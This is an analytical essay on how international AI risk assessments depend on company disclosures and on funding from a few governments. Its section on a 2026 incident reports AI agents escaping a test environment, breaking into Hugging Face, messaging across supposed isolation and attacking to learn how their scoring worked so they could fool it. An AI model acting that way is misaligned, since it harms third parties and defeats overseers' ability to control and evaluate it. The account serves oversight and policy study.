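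The cyberattack sample runs from the start of the section on cyberattacks to reference 527, near its end. The loss-of-control sample stops at the heading about whether future systems will use their capabilities to undermine control. The first row covers the first 100 references in the list, which mostly support the background chapter on what AI can do.

| Sample | References | With an asterisk | Share |
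|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 entries in the reference list | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
| Summary table of attack trends (part of the cyberattack sample) | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Loss of control | 55 | 8 | 15% |

Industry's share is lowest on loss of control, where much of the literature is arguments and laboratory experiments by outside researchers. It is highest in the summary of real attacks, because companies can see how criminals use their products and hardly anyone else can. In November 2025, for example, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion.

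Companies are also a central source of evidence on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues list as one of the main developments of 2025 that several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Outsiders learned this mostly because the developers chose to tell them.

Universities, nonprofits and governments all supply important results, though the Report doesn't sort the remaining references into these groups. Three of the four benchmarks in its chart of AI hacking skills come from outside industry. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplied the trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the data for a chart on whether two models could do the tasks needed to copy themselves onto new computers. The Report also cites an American standards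 agency's tests of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents.

The asterisks understate how much the Report depends on companies, because some are missing. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, although nearly all its authors worked at Google. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback doesn't have one either.

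Outside researchers may also need a company's help. The Report reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that its task might be a test. The source study has no asterisk, but OpenAI staff took part in it, and the company doesn't normally let outsiders see o3's raw reasoning.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish on its own, but by July somebody had reported one.

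### How the UN panel assessed the Hugging Face incident

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UN panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, was about the incident.

Neither company had all the facts at first. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found evidence that the agents were theirs, and the company said so publicly a day later.

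OpenAI then released information in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI posted updates in late July, gave a talk at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August. The report did not include the prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, was slightly shorter but contained code and evidence from its own systems.

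Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market, likely didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. The UN panel therefore depended on what the two companies were willing to release.

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could redact anything not already public, and it let them quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

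METR says that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. It also admits that it made some judgement calls partly to keep AI companies willing to invite investigators in. That concern is reasonable, and METR was right to disclose it, but a government accident investigator with legal powers wouldn't have had to worry about being invited.

The investigation was still valuable because it corrected the first account of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce answers one way or another, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700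 of them joined the attack. If the panel had written its brief in July, it would probably have repeated the wrong motive.

### What the panel could check

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents the brief, lists the brief's evidence as disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It mentions no transcripts, interviews or experiments of the panel's own. Some claims about the incident were therefore much easier for the panel to check than others.

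| Claim | Who supplied the evidence | Could the panel check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, by comparing the two companies' accounts |
| About 700 agents took part | METR and Redwood Research, using OpenAI's data | Only by relying on their analysis |
| OpenAI's safeguards for public products would have detected the attack | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's training methods caused the behaviour | OpenAI and wider research | Only in general terms |

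Even the two companies' accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's analysis. But Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI knew of its own role, so there is little doubt that the breach happened.

The third claim, a chapter heading in OpenAI's August report, is reassuring for customers, but METR had not seen the report before publication and did not try to confirm it. The panel also could not simply have repeated the test, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal prototype.

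The claim about training matters most for policy. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of causes would need researchers who can run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. The investigation could take weeks or months.

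### What the panel found

The panel's main finding is that stopping this incident does not show that people can keep control of more capable agents. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

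The panel said the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, but it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk fields manage accidents.

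It also observed that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This applies to the panel too. The panel could study this incident because the agents broke into another company, which noticed and disclosed the break-in. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard of them. An assessor who relies on disclosures will tend to study failures that reached an outsider, and those may not be typical.

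The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the Report does, so a minister who reads both should not assume that the term refers to the same danger in each. The panel uses it when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, while Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The July incident is far from meeting the Report's definition, but it arguably met the panel's briefly, since OpenAI didn't know for about a week what its agents were doing.

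The Umeå University group that criticized the panel's July report also criticized the brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate security and oversight as a mystery inside the model. They would rather rely on legal liability than on contested predictions of catastrophe. They also object that the panel read the agents' written reasoning as evidence of humanlike motives, despite a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were only shorthand.

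Their first complaint is partly unfair, because the panel did say that basic security had failed. The second is a useful caution, because the panel has better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion without reading the agents' reasoning, but explanations of why the agents attacked depend heavily on text that OpenAI supplied. METR also had to use AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to review more than a thousand very long transcripts.

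### What national institutes publish and what they keep private

National AI institutes can test a model before its release, which the assessors can't do. The UK AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to top models. It publishes some of its work, including a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. In July, OpenAI cited the institute's hacking tests as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can sustain long and complex cyber operations.

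The institute also shares findings with allied governments, some of which never become public. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced regular exchanges on what advanced AI can do and how to test it. Sensitive reports will go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Secrecy is sensible when a test shows how to attack a hospital, but it keeps the findings from the assessors. The Report's writers work from published sources, and the UN panel could hardly receive Five Eyes intelligence while it has Chinese and Russian members.

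The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and the British institute published joint reports on their tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Under its new name, it published an evaluation in September 2025 that found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and easier for attackers to hijack. Such findings are useful, but American developers give the centre access voluntarily, and if it published mainly about foreign competitors, assessors' evidence would be lopsided.

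These institutes also work together. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. It was originally meant to build a common understanding of AI safety risks and how to reduce them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

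The new name describes a narrower, more technical job: agreeing how to measure what AI systems can do. It probably also made membership easier for the American government, which had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Not everyone has adopted the name. At the UN's Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Rebecca Finlay of the nonprofit Partnership on AI still spoke of "AI Safety and Security Institutes", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

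The network has no laboratory of its own, but its members run joint tests and compare their methods. This helps assessors because results from two countries are hard to combine if each country measured something different.

### What the assessments would lose

The reference count gives a rough idea of what would happen if companies stopped publishing. The Report's cyberattack sample would shrink from 92 references to 60, and its summary of attack trends would keep only 3 of its 14 references. The writers could still describe what AI systems achieve in university experiments, but they would know much less about what criminals and foreign governments do with those systems.

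Losing the British institute would remove fewer references, but they include some of the hardest to replace. Universities can build good benchmarks, but they rarely get to test a company's best model before release. The institute's results also help readers judge whether to believe a company's own figures.

If the American centre stopped publishing, the direct loss would probably be smaller. The indirect loss could be larger, because most leading developers are American, and a government that disapproved of outside testing could encourage them to share less with London as well. There is no sign of this so far. The loss would be smallest if the network stopped publishing, as long as its members kept publishing their own results.

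Poorer countries have less to lose because they already supply and receive so little of this evidence. At the Geneva Dialogue, the Costa Rican co-chair said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". The countries and companies with the most computing power have the most influence over which risks and languages get measured. A government that wants to know whether a model is safe in its national language may find no evidence for an assessor to review.

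### Whether the supply is growing

There are good reasons to think this worry is becoming less serious. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing severe AI risks, and report that most leading developers now test new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control. Universities keep producing benchmarks, and companies publish long "system cards" that describe their own tests of each new model. The Hugging Face investigation gave outsiders unusually deep access, and OpenAI extended that access twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data.

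METR called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations. But it is a single case, and it began only after the breach had become public.

Routine access of this kind would improve political insulation, because a new government could close a public institute without ending a nonprofit's access to a company's models. The UN panel could then cite the nonprofit's findings even if the US and UK governments published nothing.

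But this access depends on a company's consent, and OpenAI could refuse it next time. Outside investigators also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, as METR acknowledged in August. More published material will help the Report and the UN panel only if it includes results the companies would have preferred to keep private.

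## The three bodies compared: whose withdrawal would stop each one

Britain is the only government that could stop the Report by itself, and it could do so without announcing a decision. No single government could stop the UN panel or the OECD's AI work, but the United States could leave either short of money. It can also block new text at the OECD while it remains a member.

| | The Report | The UN panel | The OECD's AI work |
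|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Britain employs most of the secretariat; nobody has published a budget | Staff on loan from UN bodies, plus gifts from three governments and a foundation | Compulsory fees from 38 members, plus gifts for particular projects |
| Mandate | A British promise with no expiry date | A General Assembly resolution, open to review from September 2027 | A treaty with no expiry date, and a work programme that members approve every two years |
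| Appointments | Britain chose the chair, who chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the Assembly appoints them, at present until February 2029 | Member governments appoint the Secretary-General, who leads a permanent staff |
| Text | The chair decides | The 40 members agree by broad consensus | Government committees approve many reports; the Secretary-General can publish others |
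| Evidence | Published research, including companies' reports and British government tests | Published research and companies' disclosures | News reports, experts' ratings and companies' answers to a questionnaire |

Britain plays a part in every row of the Report's column except the one for the text. Governments also play a large part in the other two columns, but almost always as a group. The three bodies differ least in the bottom row, since they all depend partly on what AI companies choose to publish. Changing their funding or mandates would not alter that.

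### How many funders each body has

A count of funders can mislead, because a body with 38 members might still get nearly all its money from two of them. A better measure is the effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared budget shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring gives the large payers more weight. If two funders each pay half, the result is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one pays 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the result is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, so the second funder adds little to the result.

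The OECD shares below are for 2023 and come from the OECD's *Member countries' budget contributions*. The UN shares are for 2025 to 2027 and come from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024).

| Budget | Largest payer | Effective number of funders | If the United States left | If the G7 acted as one funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report's UK secretariat | Britain, 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
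| OECD core budget | United States, 18.3% | 15.6 | 21.9 | 3.5 |
| UN regular budget | United States, 22% | 9.6 | 10.9 | 3.7 |

The OECD has a fifth as many members as the UN but a higher effective number of payers, because OECD members divide part of their budget equally and the UN has two very large payers. Those two, the United States and China, account for 85 percent of the UN's sum of squared shares.

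The figure of 1 for the Report is slightly low, because five of its 14 secretariat staff work for Mila in Quebec. Counting staff by employer, instead of counting money, gives about 1.8.

The UN regular budget is also only a rough guide to the UN panel's funding, because it pays for some of the panel's borrowed staff but doesn't include the gifts. The panel has four donors, so its effective number of donors can't be higher than four. If one donor gave 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the effective number would be 1.9. Nobody outside the UN can calculate the actual number until the panel publishes the amounts.

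### What the number leaves out

The formula treats every funder as a separate decision-maker, but governments often change course together. They face the same recessions, elect similar parties at similar times, and watch what the United States does. The last column of the table shows the effect. The G7 countries pay 52.7 percent of the OECD's core budget and 47.8 percent of the UN's. If they acted as a single funder, the OECD would lose its advantage and both organizations would have fewer than four effective funders.

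The real figure is between the two extremes. The G7 countries split in February 2026, when six voted for the UN panel's members and the United States voted against.

A higher effective number doesn't mean a larger budget, either. If the United States left the OECD, the effective number would rise from 15.6 to 21.9, but the budget would shrink by almost a fifth.

The calculation also uses what members owe, not what they pay, so the United States counts for 22 percent of the UN budget in 2025 even though it paid nothing that year. It can also understate the importance of a small gift that pays for something nobody else will fund, such as flights for panel members from poorer countries.

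### If the United States leaves and stops paying

Most of an American withdrawal from the Report has already happened. The United States withdrew its nominee before the 2026 edition, which still came out on time. The Report had no American funding to replace. The remaining danger is that it would have less evidence to draw on if American companies and the American testing centre published less.

For the UN panel, the most likely form of withdrawal is that the United States stays in the UN but withholds its dues. The UN can then cut spending quickly. According to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, the cuts to the 2026 budget, which abolished 2,900 posts, took less than six weeks.

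Washington has since paid some of what it owes. A UN spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that the $725 million for the regular budget had arrived, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*. That makes a crisis at the end of 2026 less likely, but the administration has requested nothing for the regular budget in 2027.

If the American money stopped again, the Secretary-General would have to decide which offices to cut, and the panel would feel the effect within the same budget year. Other members couldn't simply take over the American share, because the General Assembly has fixed each country's percentage until the end of 2027. The panel would probably still publish its annual report, with less detail and fewer translations. Its two American members could keep their seats.

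The greater risk is that the United States might ask for concessions in return for paying. In the late 1990s Congress withheld roughly $1 billion from the UN, and the dispute ended in 2001 with a deal that cut the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent. The Assembly has to agree on a new scale of dues before 2028, and will negotiate it in the same session as the possible review of the panel. American diplomats could ask for a lower share, a smaller digital office or both. Other governments might readily give up a panel that costs them little and has few committed defenders.

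An American departure from the OECD would be slower. The United States would have to give twelve months' notice and would owe dues in the meantime. Its share of the 2024 core budget was about €42 million, and the other members would have to pay 22 percent more to replace it. They may not be able to do so in one year, because under a rule the OECD (2008) adopted, no member's total assessed contribution may rise by more than 15 percent a year. If the rule still applies, the others could cover 94 percent of the old budget in the first year, about €14 million short, and the full amount in the second.

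The other members would also have to agree to cover the gap, which is less certain. The OECD's Secretary-General can commit money only after the Council of member governments has approved a budget. But if the United States left, the OECD would lose the member most likely to block new text on AI, and its existing Principles and incidents monitor would remain. If the United States stayed but didn't pay, the other members would face the same funding gap, and the United States could still veto new text.

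So far the United States has tended to leave organizations that cost it little. The 66 bodies on the January 2026 list received less than 3 percent of the money it gave international organizations in 2023, according to a review by Schaefer described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). Unpaid dues have done far more financial damage than formal withdrawals.

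### If Britain loses interest

Britain currently promotes AI safety, so this scenario concerns a later government or a change of priorities. Ordinary administrative decisions would be enough to stop the Report. A minister could decline to commission another edition, and the AI Security Institute could move nine people to other work. The institute's parent ministry also answers enquiries about the Report, at an address given in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

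The withdrawal would affect the work immediately, but the public might not notice for a year, because an edition takes about that long, has no fixed due date, and shows little outward sign of progress while it is under way.

What survived would depend on when Britain pulled out. If it did so a month before publication, Bengio and Mila could probably finish the draft and release it. If it did so at the start of a cycle, they would still have five experienced staff, a large network of willing researchers and the legal right to reuse the old text. That would be enough for a shorter expert review, perhaps like the two Key Updates of 2025, but China, India and the others might stop nominating advisers to a project that no longer had a government behind it.

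They would also lose expertise that is hard to hire. Pouget and colleagues thought the British institute's knowledgeable secretariat helped the Report significantly, and that the UN would find it difficult to build a similar one.

Losing British money would barely affect the UN panel. Britain owes about 4 percent of the UN's regular budget, or roughly $138 million in 2026, and it is not among the panel's donors. The OECD would lose 5.5 percent of its core budget, which the remaining members could replace within one year, even under the 2008 rule, by paying about 6 percent more each.

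If the loss of interest extended to the institute's testing, it would indirectly harm both. Closing the institute would stop one assessment and weaken the other two.

### If several rich democracies cut at once

Many donors can cut their funding in the same year, as they did with foreign aid in 2025. Aid from the 33 countries and associates in the OECD's main donor group fell by 23.1 percent in real terms, the largest annual drop on record, according to the OECD (2026). Focus 2030, which tracks aid budgets, reports that 26 donor countries cut their spending. The United States cut its aid by 57 percent, Germany by 17 percent, France and Britain by 11 percent each, and Japan by 6 percent.

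The United States was responsible for roughly three-quarters of the fall, so the decision was only partly collective. The cuts were also selective. OECD figures show that core contributions to the UN system fell by 27 percent, mainly because the United States cut its own by 87.2 percent, while core support for the World Bank rose by 6.4 percent. A finance ministry that wants savings looks for programmes it can defend cutting, and a bank that lends money has more political support than a panel that writes reports.

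Governments find membership dues harder to cut than aid. But the UN panel's travel money comes from gifts, which are more like aid in this respect. Two of the panel's four donors, Germany and Japan, were among the large donors that cut aid in 2025.

The UN panel would therefore suffer first. A ministry can drop a small grant in its next annual budget, and the panel's members would notice within months, when there was no money for a meeting. They could keep writing online, so the annual report would probably still appear, but members from poorer countries would find it hardest to take part.

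Cuts at the OECD would take effect more slowly. If every G7 country reduced its dues by a tenth, the core budget would shrink by about 5 percent. Members would normally agree on such a cut when they set a two-year budget, so staff would have time to plan. Projects that depend on voluntary contributions would end sooner, but the incidents monitor could probably keep running.

Whether the Report survives a round of government cuts depends on whether Britain is among those cutting. The other 28 nominating countries pay no fee, so all of them could reduce their AI budgets without delaying an edition. If Britain joined them, the Report would stop, and this time no other government would be looking for something new to fund.

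### One chair for two assessments

The Report and the UN panel are less independent of each other than they appear in the table's separate columns, because Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel. According to a World Economic Forum profile, he is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI systems meant to be safe by design. LawZero's funders include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Founders Pledge.

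The overlap goes beyond one person. Mila, which supplies part of the Report's secretariat, says that several members of its community also contributed to the UN panel's first report.

The two bodies use some of the same language. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that they aimed to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma", and the UN panel used that phrase for the same problem in July.

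Bengio has much less power in the UN panel than in the Report. As chair of the Report, he has the final say on every sentence, while on the panel he shares the chair with Ressa and needs the agreement of 38 other people. The two bodies also define loss of control differently, which would be unlikely if one person dictated both definitions.

Still, the panel can't give governments a fully independent second opinion on the Report. Tanner and colleagues summarize a July 2026 meeting where participants saw international discussions of AI risk converging, partly because the two reports cover a shared set of issues. The evidence may point clearly in one direction, or the convergence may reflect the reports' overlap in people and sources.

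The arrangement is also fragile because both bodies would lose their best-known scientist at once if Bengio fell ill, resigned or became the target of a successful political attack. The panel's second co-chair could carry on, but the Report would have to wait for Britain to choose a replacement, and there is no published procedure for that choice.

Sharing people between the two processes also has benefits. Pouget and colleagues recommended that they share some advisers, experts or staff so that the UN could draw on the expert report's technical depth. Someone who attends both sets of meetings can also stop them from duplicating work. But Pouget and colleagues also warned against too much entanglement, and having the same scientist lead both ties the two reports together about as closely as possible. It would be safer to arrange a different chair for the next edition of the Report before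 anyone is forced to, and to keep Bengio as an adviser.

### The same governments in every role

Governments can nominate advisers, pay dues, give money and host summits. A few dozen countries provide nearly all of this support, so these are not four separate sources.

The 29 countries that nominated advisers for the Report's 2026 edition owe about 64 percent of the UN's regular budget. Seventeen of them belong to the OECD and pay 58.5 percent of its core budget. Germany, Japan and Spain, the three governments that give money to the UN panel, all nominated advisers. So did the five countries that have hosted the AI summits or will host the next one: Britain, South Korea, France, India and Switzerland.

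So one change of policy can affect all three bodies at once. Within about a year and a half, the United States withdrew its nominee from the Report, voted against the UN panel's members and, according to its own budget documents, gave the OECD nothing from its main dues account in fiscal year 2025. Having three AI bodies protected the subject from that, because other governments stayed in all three. It would offer much less protection if Germany, Japan and Britain all changed their minds.

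Governments aren't always consistent, though. The administration that opposed the UN panel also asked Congress to pay the International Telecommunication Union in full and sent a White House adviser to speak at the Geneva Dialogue. Different ministries handle different bodies, and an official who values one body can sometimes keep it out of a wider quarrel. The three AI bodies are more exposed to a decision by a president or finance minister than to one by a science minister.

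### Several hosts or a larger reserve

The simplest remedy for the Report is to add a second or third host country. Canada would be the obvious candidate because Mila already supplies five staff. But the benefit depends on how the hosts divide the work and whether they tend to withdraw at the same time.

Suppose each of three hosts has a one-in-five chance of dropping out over the next five years. If any one of them could run the Report alone, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 125. If the Report needs all three, the chance that a departure stops it is almost one in two. If half of each host's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a recession or American pressure, the Report would stop about one time in ten even if any one host could run it alone. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for other numbers. Two hosts with different politics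 and complete teams would protect the Report better than five similar hosts that each supplied a fifth of the staff.

Longer-term funding would help both the Report and the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues wanted the expert report to have a permanent home, a long-term funding commitment and a lasting mandate. A three-year pledge would outlast many ministers, but a later parliament could still cancel it, so money already in a trust would be safer.

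An endowment would be even safer, but much more expensive. The social progress panel planned for €2.5 million a year. If the trustees spent 4 percent of the endowment annually, a body with that budget would need €62.5 million at the start. Governments rarely pay for 25 years of anything in advance. The most likely source is a foundation, and much of the philanthropic money for AI work comes from people who made fortunes in technology. The founders would also have to decide who appoints the trustees, which again raises the question of who controls the body.

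A body with a guaranteed income may also outlive its usefulness and become what Gray calls a "zombie". A fixed term of perhaps ten years, funded in advance and with a public review near the end, would limit both this risk and the risk of a withdrawal stopping the body's work.

### Moving the Report to an academy or university

A scientific academy or a university could host the Report without putting it under any ministry. Pouget and colleagues compared possible hosts on four criteria: competence, independence from any one government or company, robustness to political disputes, and participation from around the world.

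| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Those ratings are from August 2024, and at least one is outdated. The network of institutes looked robust then because its members were few, friendly and technical. The network and its two leading members have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, and few people would now call the network the candidate least exposed to politics.

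The International Science Council has the opposite problem. Its independence and worldwide membership are strengths, but its funding often comes project by project, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that it could deal with industry from as strong a position as a body with closer ties to governments. A company can ignore a federation of academies without the risk it would take by ignoring a ministry.

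Academies already have a small part in the Report. The Royal Society in London and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences both reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition, and either might offer the Report an office and a respected name. But most universities and academies depend on public money, so moving the Report to one in Britain would usefully make the minister's influence less direct without removing it entirely.

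### A fast expert report and a slower UN one

The 2024 paper proposed dividing the job between a yearly expert report and a broader UN report. The UN would take several years over each edition and let governments help shape the text, so that they couldn't easily disown the findings.

The General Assembly's panel has a broad subject, as the plan suggested, but it departs from the plan by publishing every year and not having governments approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a very similar design because they feared that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the treatment of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings.

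The result is two expert reports produced quickly, and no slower report that governments have agreed to. This may be the better arrangement for now, because a plenary of 193 governments would have given the United States, China and Russia a say over every line. The American delegation would have had far more influence there than it had in the Assembly. Negotiations could also have stalled, as they have at the IPCC, whose members have failed for three years to agree on a timetable.

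Pouget and colleagues also described a model that lies between these extremes. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has 31 member countries, whose governments supply data and review drafts but don't approve the reports. The General Assembly acknowledges each report in a resolution, which gives it some official standing. They thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic questions. The UN panel has nevertheless become similar to this model, and an annual resolution would let governments show with little effort that they had read the panel's work. The United States might vote against it, but a single vote couldn't change the text.

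The two AI reports could also be formally linked. One option in the paper is a memorandum in which the UN asks for the expert report each year as an input to its own. The link should not make either report wait for the other, because a dispute in New York could then delay both.

### The objection from relevance

A body can be so well protected from governments that they stop reading its reports. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the balance between credibility and relevance the central dilemma of scientific advice. Officials have a reason to want the answers if they helped choose the questions, but they may just file away a report they first see on publication day.

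The consultations before the Geneva Dialogue gave some support to this worry. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. A panel of independent experts left entirely to itself might therefore write an excellent report on a subject that was only the second or third priority for most ministers.

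Diplomats want the UN panel to be both insulated from politics and useful to governments. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting in New York where diplomats heard that the panel's credibility depended on insulation from political and commercial pressure. They also heard that policymakers need clear priorities more than exhaustive technical detail, and that governments had asked for practicality, relevance and attention to development. Only people who talk to governments regularly are likely to know those priorities.

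There is also a democratic argument that, because nobody elected the experts, a government that disagrees with them should have some way to say so. If it has none, it may leave, or support a rival body where its views count for more.

But the record so far doesn't suggest that governments ignore reports they haven't approved. Participants in the July meeting said that the Report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's law on reporting AI incidents draws partly on the Report. No government had approved any of the text. The Stern Review of 2006, a British study of the economics of climate change, also influenced the UN's work without any formal arrangement.

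These examples don't fully answer the objection. China had a nominee on the Report's advisory panel, so it had some part in the process, and a powerful government promoted the Stern Review. The examples suggest that governments need to take part but don't need a veto. The American case fits too, because without an American nominee the Report is less relevant in Washington, however freely its writers can work.

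The case for more insulation is therefore strongest for money and the final text, where a sponsor's change of mind can stop or distort the work, and weakest for the choice of questions. Pouget and colleagues proposed that policymakers endorse the scope of the expert report and then leave the writing to the scientists. The UN panel's co-chairs already hear governments' views up to twice a year. The Report could ask its 32 nominating governments and organizations for questions at the start of each edition, publish the list, and explain which ones the writers had declined to answer. This would require little more than a meeting, and it would give ministers whose questions were listed a reason to read the report.
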